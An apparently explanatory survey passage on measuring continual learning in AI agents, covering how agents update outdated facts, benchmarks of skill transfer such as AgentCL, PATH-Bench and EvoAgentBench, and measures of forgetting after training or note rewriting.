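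Some scenarios are also ambiguous. In one, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot, and the expected conclusion is that they have moved, though they could be on holiday. Experts reviewed every scenario, but asking the user might be more sensible than silently changing the address.

### Three ways for an update to fail

As in the previous section, the assistant can fail at access, by not retrieving Reyes's record, or at use, by retrieving the record but still answering "Berg". Updating adds a third possible failure, in which the assistant doesn't detect that Reyes's appointment made Berg's record obsolete.

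Chao and colleagues traced all three in LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested:

| Failure | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | When new information arrived and the system recalled the old memory it affected, did it mark that memory for updating? | Only 3.3% of the time |
| Not retrieving | Was the new information among the 20 memories retrieved for the question? | Missing in 22.5% of cases for the first two probes, 32.2% for the third |
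| Not acting | With the new information retrieved, was the answer still wrong? | 56.1% for state resolution, 99.0% for premise resistance, 78.6% for policy adaptation |

Better search could fix only the problem in the middle row. *MemConflict* (2026) more directly isolates the ability to notice a conflict, using questions about whether the history contains two incompatible values.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests retrieval on 892 real facts that changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A question like "Which team does Peter Sagan play for now?" matches the old and new records about equally well. Ordinary similarity search put an outdated record first 53% of the time. Choosing the more recent of the two best matches put the current record first 92.5% of the time, up from 46.4%. When later records used short forms of the names, as people do in conversation, the same method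 put the current record first only 73.7% of the time.

Ranking the current record first doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Murshed compared two methods that returned the same top record for all 468 test questions but filled the rest of the context differently. When the records showed no dates, answer accuracy differed between the methods by 29.5 points with one model and 65.6 points with another. Murshed therefore recommends also measuring contamination, the share of questions for which the top results contain both a current and an outdated version.

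In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how much one outdated record lowers a model's accuracy. They gave two models 74 questions, each with four statements from FactConsolidation that included the newest fact. When the other three statements were unrelated, both models answered every question correctly. When one of those three was the obsolete fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error was the outdated answer. Retrieval can't account for these errors, because the models were always given the newest fact, but pretraining may account for some of them, because the old facts were often true in the real world.

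### How quickly should a belief change?

An agent that always uses the newest record will sometimes be wrong. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. Reyes may have replaced Berg as chief executive. The record about Berg may have been a mistake, in which case Berg is also the wrong answer to the question about the previous chief executive. Or both records may be right, because Berg runs the parent company and Reyes runs a subsidiary. A test in which the newest record is always correct can't show whether an agent can distinguish these cases.

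The tests described here also don't vary how often a change is repeated, so they don't measure updating speed. A simple measure would be the number of times an agent sees its old answer contradicted before it gives the new one and keeps giving it. Testers could also count the mistakes it makes in the meantime, such as queries to the old price column after the database migration in Continual Learning Bench.

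The fastest update isn't always the best one, because the right speed depends on the evidence. Bayes' rule gives a standard for comparison. If each independent report is $L$ times as likely when Reyes has the job as when Berg does, then after $n$ reports

$$\frac{P(\text{Reyes})}{P(\text{Berg})} = \text{starting odds} \times L^{n}$$

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 99 against Reyes. One mildly reliable report ($L = 10$) brings them to 10 to 99, and a second brings them to 100 to 99, just above even. A single official announcement ($L = 1{,}000$) is enough to pass even odds. Ten copies of the same rumour should count as one report. An agent requires too much evidence if it needs five official announcements to change its records, and too little if it changes them after a single rumour.

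FactConsolidation can't measure gullibility because it rewards a system for accepting false claims, such as that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. STALE's premise resistance comes closer, but its false premises were once true and are mentioned in passing, not presented as corrections. A direct test would mix true and false corrections from sources of varying reliability and report how often the system accepts each kind. If one system accepts 95% of true corrections and 80% of false ones, while another accepts 80% and 10%, a test with only true corrections would rank the first higher, even though the second is much better at telling them apart, with a gap of 70 percentage points between its two rates compared with 15 for the first.

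## How is skill transfer measured?

The basic measure of skill transfer is an agent's success on task B after learning task A, minus its success on B from a fresh start:

$$\text{transfer}_{A \to B} = S(B \mid A) - S(B \mid \varnothing)$$

The forward-transfer formula for an accuracy matrix averages a similar difference over a whole stream, so it can't show which earlier task helped.

Suppose the coding assistant, starting fresh, speeds up 50% of the slow queries in a stock-control system. After a stream of related tasks in the billing database, it succeeds on 62%, and after an unrelated stream of release notes, it succeeds on 47%. Transfer is +12 points from the billing work and −3 points from the release notes.

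The unrelated stream is a control. If both streams had raised the score to 62%, the assistant might only have learned how to use its tools or what format the grader accepts. But the score was 15 points higher after the billing stream than after the release notes, so something specific to database work probably helped.

How likely this is depends on the number of test tasks. With 100 independent tasks in each condition, the 95% margin on the 12-point gain is about ±14 points, so the gain could be due to chance. With 400 tasks, the margin is about ±7 points. Confirming the 3-point loss would take more than 2,000 tasks per condition. Using the same tasks in every condition reduces the noise.

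Success rates can also miss part of the benefit of earlier work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses machine-learning research projects as tasks, each with a fixed budget, and measures how earlier work changes an agent's starting point, exploration and final result. An agent might start with a better idea and still get no better a final result than one that started fresh.

### Repetition, near transfer and far transfer

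Repetition requires only memory, as when an assistant sees the same slow database query twice and reuses its saved fix. Near transfer is success on a similar task that needs some adaptation, such as moving from a billing database to a stock control database. Far transfer is success in a different domain. If debugging databases made the assistant better at checking contracts, the improvement would have to come from something general, such as a habit of testing one explanation at a time.

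No sharp line separates near transfer from far transfer, so researchers who claim transfer need to specify what changed between learning and testing. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) does this with newly designed text games whose rules are hidden. Agents play either the same instance of a game repeatedly or changing instances. An agent that improves only on a repeated instance may have memorised moves, while one that also improves on changing instances has learned something about the rules.

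*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests whether agents can combine skills. An agent completes two basic tasks and then attempts an advanced task related to both. The researchers compare its success with that of an agent that had no learning phase.

The label "new task" can overstate how far skills transfer. *CLIN* (2023) tested an agent from the Allen Institute for AI in ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments. Before the agent had practiced in the new setting, earlier experience raised its score by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks. But the new tasks were still science experiments in the same simulated world, so this was near transfer.

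### Streams with reusable solutions

In an ordinary task stream, nobody knows whether an earlier task contains anything useful for a later one. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) addresses this with "compositional" streams, in which earlier tasks contain partial solutions, evidence or workflows that later tasks can reuse. In coding, for example, a later program might need a function that an earlier task asked for. *AgentCL* compares these streams with "naive" ones, which don't guarantee such overlap.

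The tasks cover coding, deep research, and language understanding and reasoning. Agents go through a stream of tasks twice and then attempt held-out tasks. The first pass measures plasticity, because the agent has to learn as it goes. The second measures stability, because useful experience from the first should still help. The held-out tasks measure generalisation.

Shu and colleagues found that memory designs were hard to tell apart on naive streams but differed more clearly in plasticity on compositional streams. Memory often produced small gains on naive streams and held-out tasks, and it sometimes made performance worse.

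The following published coding scores illustrate the three measurements:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compositional stream | 66.7% |
| Naive stream | 44.5% |
| Both coding sets, first pass | 66.7% |
| Both coding sets, second pass | 64.6% |
| Held-out tasks after a compositional stream | 71.7% |
| Held-out tasks after a naive stream | 70.8% |

The 22-point gap between the streams does not measure transfer, because the compositional tasks may be easier. Calculating a transfer gain would require the score without memory on each stream. The held-out scores differ by less than a point, which gives no sign that agents learned much more about new problems by practicing with reusable solutions. This comparison is also weak, because the scores may come from different memory designs.

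### Helpful and harmful histories

PATH-Bench, which tests one repeated probe task along a stream, goes further and estimates how much each task helps or harms every other. Yang and colleagues took 120 coding tasks and 120 tool-use tasks. Within each set, they showed a model one task as a worked example and then gave it another:

$$M_{i,j} = S(t_j \mid t_i) - S(t_j \mid \varnothing)$$

If a model solves task $j$ 40% of the time alone and 60% of the time after seeing task $i$, the matrix entry for the pair is +20 points. The order of the tasks matters because $i$ may help $j$ more than $j$ helps $i$. Each set has 14,280 ordered pairs. A pair counted as helpful, neutral or harmful only if the results of at least two of three models agreed, using each model's average over five runs.

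A worked example is only a substitute for learning, because it puts the right experience directly in the context window, whereas an agent has to store that experience, find it later and decide to use it. Testing with worked examples takes much less compute than training an agent separately on every pair.

Yang and colleagues then built streams for each probe. Every stream had five helpful warm-up tasks, followed by 100 tasks, 70% of which were helpful in one condition and harmful in the other. They tested eight agents, all running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 50 streams per condition.

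These are the results for coding, in percentage points. Forward transfer compares later probes with the score before any experience. The last two columns compare later probes with the score after the warm-up, and are calculated by subtracting forgetting from backward transfer.

| Agent | What it stores | Forward transfer, helpful history | Forward transfer, harmful history | Change since warm-up, helpful | Change since warm-up, harmful |
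|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Past interactions | +0.7 | +5.1 | −5.3 | −14.9 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Past interactions | +4.6 | +7.0 | +5.0 | −10.2 |
| Clin | Causal rules | +3.2 | +7.0 | −2.4 | −9.8 |
| AWM | Workflows | −4.7 | −8.4 | −2.7 | −7.2 |
| SimpleMem | Compressed guidance | +1.4 | +5.8 | +1.8 | −5.8 |
| MemRL | Experiences weighted by past reward | +0.8 | +5.4 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| AutoSkill | Skills | +6.7 | +6.7 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
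| SkillClaw | Skills | −1.9 | −4.7 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

Six of the eight agents show more forward transfer after a harmful history than after a helpful one, mostly because forward transfer includes gains made during the warm-up, before the history begins. BGE-M3 RAG's probe score rose by about 20 points during the warm-up in the harmful condition, but by only 6 in the helpful one. The harmful history then removed 15 of the 20 points, and the remaining 5 still count as positive forward transfer. The change since the warm-up measures the history's effect better, and by that measure seven of the eight agents did worse with harmful histories.

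There was little transfer on the tool-use tasks. Even with helpful histories, no agent's forward transfer exceeded 0.8 points, and AutoSkill, the best on coding, fell to −5.1. Agents that stored specific experiences tended to do better on the single-turn coding tasks, while those that stored more abstract rules and workflows tended to do better on the multi-turn tool-use tasks. These results come from one underlying model and two kinds of task, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

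Yang and colleagues added a step that checked each piece of retrieved experience against the current task before use, and either kept its details, reduced it to general guidance or dropped it. With this step, forward transfer rose in 10 of 12 comparisons across three agents, which suggests that choosing what to reuse is a large part of the transfer problem.

### The order of the tasks

The order of tasks can change how agents rank against each other. Yang and colleagues ran four agents on 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench, an earlier benchmark, in two orders with three random seeds each. One agent, Clin, had the highest average performance in one order and the lowest in the other. It also fell from first to third in forward transfer.

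A second experiment showed that recent tasks matter most. Eight agents took the same coding probe three times, with five helpful or harmful tasks between consecutive probes. Helpful tasks raised the next probe score for all eight. After harmful tasks, four agents' scores fell, including a 14.7-point drop for BGE-M3 RAG, but the other four still improved. Seven agents recovered when helpful tasks followed harmful ones, while five lost some of their gain when the order was reversed.

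The coding assistant could score differently on a test of stock-control skills the day after a week of database work than the day after a week of release notes. A transfer score from a single task order may therefore reflect the last few tasks more than everything the agent has learned. Testers can run the tasks in several orders and report the spread of scores as well as the average.

### What agents store and reuse

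*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested replay, in which the agent rereads earlier experience before a new task. Replay had limited benefit because much of the old experience was irrelevant and it filled the context window. Splitting past experience into groups and taking a vote among the resulting answers worked better.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, instead had agents write skills, meaning reusable instructions for a kind of task. The benchmark has 20 tasks from 15 fields and also grades the skill itself and the steps the agent takes. Every method of writing skills beat having none, but no method was best across all tasks and models, and stronger models didn't reliably write better skills. Repeated revision helped when agents got outside feedback, but when they relied only on their own, the skills drifted away from what worked.

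Two newer benchmarks test reuse between different tasks. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, follow agents through long streams, while Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAgentBench*, separate the tasks for learning from the tasks for testing. The four designs allow quite different things:

| Benchmark | What the agent may store | What it can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| LifelongAgentBench | Past interactions | Named database and command-line skills that recur across tasks |
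| SkillLearnBench | Written skills | A skill on further instances of the same task |
| ContinualSkillBench | History, feedback and written skills | Core skills shared by 100 different tasks in one domain |
| EvoAgentBench | Past cases, strategies, prompts or skills | Procedures shared with different training tasks in the same domain |

SkillLearnBench comes closest to testing repetition, because a skill only has to work on another instance of the task that produced it. The last two are better tests of near transfer.

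### Do written skills beat keeping the history?

ContinualSkillBench has five streams of tasks, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. Each stream goes from easier to harder tasks and draws on three core skills. The agent gets feedback after every task and can then write or revise skills. In the control runs, the researchers reset the agent's history and skills before each task.

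Keeping experience raised the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it helped in 13 of 15 combinations of model and domain. Guan and colleagues then tested how much of this came from the skills, using GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three domains. They let some agents keep their history and feedback but not write skills. These are the scores on tasks for which every set-up produced a valid answer:

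| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fresh start for every task | 0.469 |
| History and feedback in context | 0.585 |
| History, feedback and written skills | 0.582 |

On average, agents given written skills as well as their history scored no better than agents given history alone. The skills helped on tasks with short answers that had to match exactly, raising the score in five of six comparisons and tying in the other. On open-ended work, agents did better with history alone in five of six comparisons, perhaps because a written procedure made them repeat an earlier approach.

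The comparison doesn't show that skills could replace the history, because the agents with skills also had the history. It also covers streams of only 100 tasks. After a year of work, the history might no longer fit in the context window, and a short skill file could matter much more.

Some of the benefit may come from learning the expected answer format rather than from skill transfer. On healthcare questions with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86%, with or without written skills. The model may have learned some medical reasoning, or it may have learned from the feedback how to write answers the grader would accept. A control stream with the same answer format but unrelated content would help separate these explanations.

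Writing more skills did not indicate better learning either. GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. Many of GPT-4o's skills were tied to a single task, so the model had more to search through but little more it could reuse.

### Testing whether a procedure carries over

Gao and colleagues wanted test tasks that were related to earlier work but couldn't be solved by copying an old answer. They collected attempts by three models at 2,605 tasks in web research, algorithms, software engineering and office work. They then used these attempts to extract "abilities", such as a way to check search results or find a bug. Each ability has a description that includes when to use the procedure and when not to.

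They merged two descriptions only if both referred to the same operation, not just the same topic. This left 170 abilities. They then chose 528 training tasks and 267 different test tasks, so that each test task shared at least one ability with a training task.

Three automatic methods learned from the training tasks. The researchers also tested Anchor Skill, a reference method that receives skills written by the benchmark's own extraction process and is told which group of skills suits each test task. The table gives average transfer in percentage points across two harnesses and four domains:

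| Method | What it reuses | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma-4-31B | Combinations where it lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memento | The most similar past case | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 | 7 of 24 |
| ReasoningBank | Strategies drawn from past cases | +3.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | 6 of 24 |
| GEPA | One rewritten prompt for all test tasks | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.7 | 4 of 24 |
| Anchor Skill | Chosen skills | +7.5 | +10.5 | +5.8 | 0 of 24 |

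Many of the individual changes are small compared with their margins of error, but Memento's worst result is too large to dismiss. With one harness, it cut Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on software engineering from 45.8% to 9.5%. Memento looks for past tasks with similar wording, and tasks with similar wording can need different fixes.

Anchor Skill shows that the training tasks contained something worth reusing. But comparing it directly with the automatic methods isn't fair, because its group of skills was chosen using an analysis of the test tasks that included their correct answers. Some of its advantage may come from this hint about what kind of procedure to try. The automatic methods had to work that out themselves, as a deployed agent would.

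Gao and colleagues also counted how many turns the agents took. With Qwen3.5-27B in the OpenClaw harness, Memento raised success by about 1.5 points on average but used 41% more turns. Anchor Skill reduced turns in four of six combinations of model and harness. Two methods with the same gain in success could therefore differ greatly in how many turns they take.

### Does built-in overlap make transfer too easy?

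If researchers design two tasks to use the same skill, it may seem unsurprising that learning one helps with the other. *Continual Learning Bench* makes a related criticism of LifelongAgentBench and SkillLearnBench. Their tasks follow predefined lists of skills, such as particular database operations, so an agent doesn't have to discover any hidden structure. A strong model may also already know those operations.

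*GDPevo* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks, argues that researchers can't reliably attribute a later improvement to experience unless they design the training and test tasks to share something transferable. Without that known overlap, a failure is hard to explain too. If the billing stream doesn't help with stock control, the assistant may have learned nothing, or the two systems may have had nothing useful in common.

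*MC-EvoBench* (2026) shows why failed transfer is hard to interpret. Related experience in the game Minecraft produced no stable transfer. It didn't improve either of two tests involving tools, and a small gain with a different species of wood depended on a single random seed. Every confidence interval included zero. On their own, such results can't show whether the learner was poor or the experience wasn't very useful.

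The results so far mostly support using known overlap. Transfer is still difficult with it. Every test task in EvoAgentBench had related training, yet the automatic methods lowered the score in 17 of 72 combinations. Anchor Skill's gains make those failures informative because they show that the same kind of experience could have been used better.

The objection still applies to the size of the gains. Gao and colleagues selected test tasks with related training and room for improvement, and caution that their figures don't estimate the gain on a random set of tasks. Guan and colleagues found that 69.5% of the eligible tasks in their streams reused at least one earlier core skill. A real assistant's tasks might overlap much less. Testers could report transfer at several levels of overlap, including none, and then measure the overlap in the work the agent will actually do.

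### How much evidence is there for far transfer?

There is very little evidence for far transfer, from one domain to another, mainly because few benchmarks test for it. EvoAgentBench links training and test tasks only within a domain. ContinualSkillBench runs law, finance and its other domains as separate streams, and PATH-Bench never tests whether coding experience helps with tool use. AgentCL's held-out coding tasks come after streams of other coding tasks, so they measure transfer only within coding.

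Anchor Skill carries over between models. Gao and colleagues built its skills from the work of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models, and those skills helped Qwen and Gemma models. This is evidence that one model can use another's procedures, but because the domain stayed the same, it doesn't show whether skills transfer between domains, such as from software engineering to web research.

Researchers could test far transfer with existing streams. An agent could complete the 100 law tasks from ContinualSkillBench and then attempt the finance tasks, and researchers could compare its finance score with a fresh agent's. GPT-5.3-Codex starting fresh scores 0.435 on finance, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The agent trained on law might score higher only because it learned to read instructions carefully or match the grader's format, so it would also have to beat an agent that had practised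 those habits on 100 simple tasks requiring no legal reasoning.

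## How is forgetting caused by new learning measured?

The basic test for forgetting measures a fixed set of older abilities before and after an update, which can be a round of training or a month of new notes. This set can include anything the system could already do at release, whereas the accuracy matrix covers only the tasks in a stream.

Suppose a coding assistant scores 80% on each of 20 abilities. After an update, 19 scores are unchanged, but the score for writing database migrations drops to 20%. The average falls by only 3 points (60 / 20), so a developer who sees only the average might think the update was harmless. Testers should report the change in every ability, or at least the largest drop alongside the average.

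Testing many abilities also produces false alarms. With 200 questions per ability and scores near 80%, an unchanged system's scores on two different sets of questions will differ by more than about 8 points one time in 20. With 20 abilities, that's roughly one false alarm per update. Reusing the same questions reduces the noise, and testers can check any large drop with fresh ones. They should also retest a copy of the system that didn't get the update, because a change in the tools or the grader can lower scores too.

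### Which abilities belong in the set?

The set should cover the abilities people rely on, including ones the system hasn't used lately. For the coding assistant, that means programming languages it seldom uses as well as those in its recent work. Reasoning and factual knowledge belong in the set because many other tasks depend on them. Instruction following also belongs, since a correct answer in the wrong format can still break the program that reads it.

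Safety behaviour includes refusing harmful requests and asking before taking an irreversible action. Testers also need to include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, introduced separate measures for general ability, instruction following and safety. Each is an average change since before training. For $M$ tests of general ability,

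$$\Delta R_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(R_{t,i}-R_{0,i}\right)$$

where $R_{0,i}$ is the original score on test $i$ and $R_{t,i}$ is the score after training on task $t$. They trained five chat models, with 7 or 13 billion weights, on eight tasks in order. The tasks included classifying central bank statements, completing code and simplifying German news articles. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat:

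| Ability | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 46.56 | 46.43 | −0.13 |
| Mathematics | 26.08 | 3.49 | −22.59 |
| Reasoning | 40.23 | 30.11 | −10.12 |
| Questions in several languages | 23.47 | 33.23 | +9.76 |
| Reading comprehension | 70.55 | 77.89 | +7.34 |
| Common sense | 76.22 | 76.50 | +0.28 |
| Average | 47.19 | 44.61 | −2.58 |

The model lost most of its ability in mathematics, but gains in languages and reading hid much of the loss. Backward transfer can fail to reflect such a loss at all. When Wang and colleagues mixed older examples into the training data, the same model's backward transfer over the eight tasks was slightly positive (+2.6%), but its mathematics score still fell to 3.03.

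The training data may explain part of this. Two of the eight tasks were mathematical, and their answers were numbers without any working. When the researchers added written reasoning to the training data, the mathematics score ended up 12.7 points higher than after ordinary training. But that model also trained on far fewer examples, which could account for some of the difference.

For instruction following, GPT-4 compared answers from the original and trained models, and the trained models did markedly worse. For safety, it compared their answers to 178 prompts about hateful speech, and most comparisons were ties. This is only weak evidence that safety behaviour survives training, because it covers one kind of harm, ordinary training tasks and models from 2023. The benchmark is still in use. For example, *SAE-FD* (2026) tests a newer training method on it.

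### Comparing methods at equal new learning

Researchers can compare forgetting fairly only between models that have learned about the same amount, because a training method may cause little forgetting just by teaching the model little. Suppose one method raises a model's score on a new skill from 40% to 50% and lowers its scores on older abilities by 2 points, while another raises the new skill to 80% and lowers the older scores by 6 points. The first method might lower the older scores by 15 points if training continued until the new skill reached 80%.

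Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, compared three methods this way. Their own method uses a model with a pool of a million memory slots among its weights, of which it reads only a tiny fraction for each token. Training changes only the slots that matter most for the new material. The method scores each slot $i$ by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

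where $c(i)$ is how often the new batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of general text, and $b(i)$ is how many of those batches also read it. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that all of them read scores zero, because log(1001/1001) = 0. Training therefore leaves that slot alone, however often the new material uses it.

Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, to models with about 1.3 billion weights, then tested the models on NaturalQuestions, an older set of factual questions. At the same level of new learning, the NaturalQuestions score fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, by 71% with low-rank adapters, and by 11% with sparse updates, which changed 500 slots per batch. These falls are relative to a low starting score, which was about 0.14 out of 1 for the ordinary model.

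The methods also used different optimizers, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes, but the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same one. With the optimizer that suited the sparse method best, low-rank adapters lost about 36% on the older questions but reached 0.58 on the new facts, while the sparse method exceeded 0.7. The 36% figure alone would greatly understate how much the adapters forgot at equal levels of learning.

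A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory slots to already pretrained models. Sparse updates again caused little forgetting, while full training taught the models less and severely damaged their mathematical reasoning. In both papers, the models mainly learned factual answers, which a system could also look up in external memory. The method would be more valuable if it worked for skills that are hard to retrieve as text, such as debugging.

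#### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning, using whole curves instead of single models. In supervised training, a model learns to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from a reward. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model with each method, using different settings, and plotted each version's score on the new task against its average on six older benchmarks. The upper edge of each plot shows the least forgetting the method achieved at each level of new learning.

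Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on older tasks nearly unchanged. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task but weakened older abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. On science questions, supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all showed this trade-off, so using a larger model did not prevent it.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that could predict the forgetting, and the best they found was how far training had changed the model's answers on the new task. They measured this by the KL divergence, which compares the original model's probability for each answer, $\pi_0(y)$, with the trained model's, $\pi(y)$:

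$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

In this invented example, a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C:

| Model | A | B | C | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Trained on its own successful answers | 62% | 37% | 1% | 99% | 0.43 |
| Trained on examples that always give B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 99% | 2.20 |

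Both trained models are 99% accurate, but the second no longer produces a correct answer that it used to produce most often. *RL's Razor* predicts that the second model would forget more than the first.

In a small image classifier, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In language models it accounted for 71%. When the researchers trained the classifier on supervised labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from keeping the model's answers close to its old ones, rather than from the reward itself.

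This measure is convenient because it needs no tests of older abilities, but a single number can't show which ability a model has lost. There is also no evidence yet that the relationship holds for the largest models.

#### Learning from examples with less forgetting

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea where there are examples to learn from but no reward. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a question together with an expert's answer. Another copy sees only the question and writes its own response. Training then moves the second copy's word probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher stays fairly close to the original model because it is the same model with the expert's answer in its context window.

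These are the results after training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions:

| Training | Science questions | Older abilities, average | Instruction following | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 74.3 | 65.8 |
| Supervised | 66.2 | 53.4 | 35.3 | 54.8 |
| Supervised, then a repair stage | 66.0 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 63.4 |
| Supervised, with reweighted examples | 54.8 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 67.0 |
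| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 68.9 |

The models in the second and third rows both scored about 66 on science, so the repair stage recovered almost 7 points of older ability at the same level of new learning. The model trained with reweighted examples matched the repaired model's average of 60.2 on older abilities, but it had learned much less science. The self-distilled model learned more and forgot less than any of the others, so it ranks first without any adjustment for learning.

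Self-distillation lowered the average by only 1 point, but that average includes a 7.5-point drop in instruction following. The method also took about four times as long as supervised training and did worse on a 3-billion-weight model, which was less able to learn from the example in its context. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines failures of related methods in models that reason at length before answering, so the result may not carry over to all such models.

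None of these experiments tested whether the models still refused harmful requests. One of the six older benchmarks covers common misconceptions, but it measures truthfulness, not refusals. A method that preserves reading, coding and general knowledge could still weaken safety behaviour, and these scores would not show it.

### Is a lost skill erased or just out of reach?

A score of zero can mean that training has destroyed a skill or that the model no longer recognises when to use it. A destroyed skill has to be trained again, but if the model only fails to recognise when to use the skill, a better prompt or a way to select the right weights may be enough.

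In *TRACE*, the mathematics score collapsed even though the test supplied eight worked examples with each question, so the loss wasn't simply due to a missing reminder to show the working. But worked examples are only one way to elicit a skill, and another method might have recovered it.

The experiment in which naming a skill restored much of a model's lost performance also tracked what happened as training continued. Qiu and colleagues taught an 8-billion-weight Qwen model one family of skills and then trained it on the next. They tested the earlier family as they went, with and without the skill's name:

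| Training method | Score just after learning | Updates until the score reached zero | Score at that point with the skill named | Score with the name after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 77.45% | 8 | 76.96% | 58.82% |
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 84.31% | 6 | 84.07% | 57.60% |
| SKILL0, which gradually withdraws written instructions | 84.07% | 10 | 77.70% | 0% |

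Access to the skill failed first, within ten updates, while the ability to carry it out was almost intact. With more training, that ability declined too. The skill might therefore be easy to recover at the time of an early test with the name, but much less of it might remain if the same test is run a little later.

Reinforcement learning did not protect against forgetting here, although models trained with it forgot little in *RL's Razor*. *RL's Razor* tracked broad abilities from before the new training, while Qiu and colleagues tracked a skill the model had only just learned, and counted an answer as correct only if the entire workflow matched. A method that limits one kind of forgetting may not limit the other.

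One model can also show both kinds of loss. After training on five skill families with Learning without Forgetting, an established method, a model scored zero on the first four. Naming the skills brought the scores to 1%, 58%, 0% and 74%. The first and third families may have been erased, though failing after the skill is named doesn't prove it. Testers could also retrain the model on a few old examples and check whether it relearns the skill faster than a model that never had it.

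Qiu and colleagues used this result to design a system that freezes a separate set of adapter weights for each skill family and updates only a small classifier that chooses among them. The system averaged 65.95% across two task orders, within 1.9 points of a method that kept retraining on old examples. The adapters for older skills can't get worse because their weights never change, but the model can still fail when the classifier chooses the wrong set.

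### How a system with fixed weights gets worse

An agent's behaviour depends on its notes as well as its weights, so new notes can damage old abilities. To measure this, testers can save copies of the notes and test the same abilities with each copy and with no notes. Suppose the coding assistant scores 85% with its January notes, 78% with its June notes and 80% with none. The June notes lower its score by 7 points compared with the January notes and by 2 points compared with no notes. Restoring the January notes should bring the score back to 85%, which would confirm that the change in notes caused the drop.

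As in retention tests, the notes must not change during the test. For this reason, *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) freezes learned skills before the test.

Repeated rewriting can degrade an agent's notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly condensed their experience into general lessons. They grouped unrelated episodes and drew lessons that were too broad or fitted only a narrow run of tasks. Each rewrite started from the previous one, so small errors accumulated. If every rewrite kept 98% of the useful details, about 36% would be left after 50 rewrites.

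In one test, agents that rewrote their notes in place scored 43.2%, agents that only added new notes scored 50.0%, and agents that kept the raw records of their work scored 76.6%. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems its notes came from, so a change in the tasks can't explain the decline. Raw records take up more space, however, and may not remain practical after a year of work.

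#### A good note in the wrong place

A correct note can still do damage if the agent applies it too widely. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that repairs faulty programs. The faults fall into nine families, such as errors at the boundaries of a range or in sorting. After each round, the agent can revise a 360-character note.

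In the first round, the agent learned a useful rule about boundaries. The researchers then compared what happened when it used that rule for every family, only for boundary problems, or not at all. They kept the rule and the saved repairs the same and changed only which tasks received the rule:

| Where the agent uses its notes | Average score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Every family | 0.713 |
| Nowhere, because it never updates | 0.775 |
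| Only the family that produced the note | 0.816 |

Sharing the rule made the agent perform worse than if it had learned nothing. In 27 further runs, where the agent kept learning under each arrangement, separate notes beat shared notes by 0.063 and beat never updating by 0.055. But the benchmark labels each task with its family, and a deployed assistant would have to work out the family for itself.

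Testing notes before saving them can help. Cheng and colleagues give a condition for when accepting updates improves an agent on average:

$$\pi\,\alpha\,G > (1-\pi)\,\beta\,L$$

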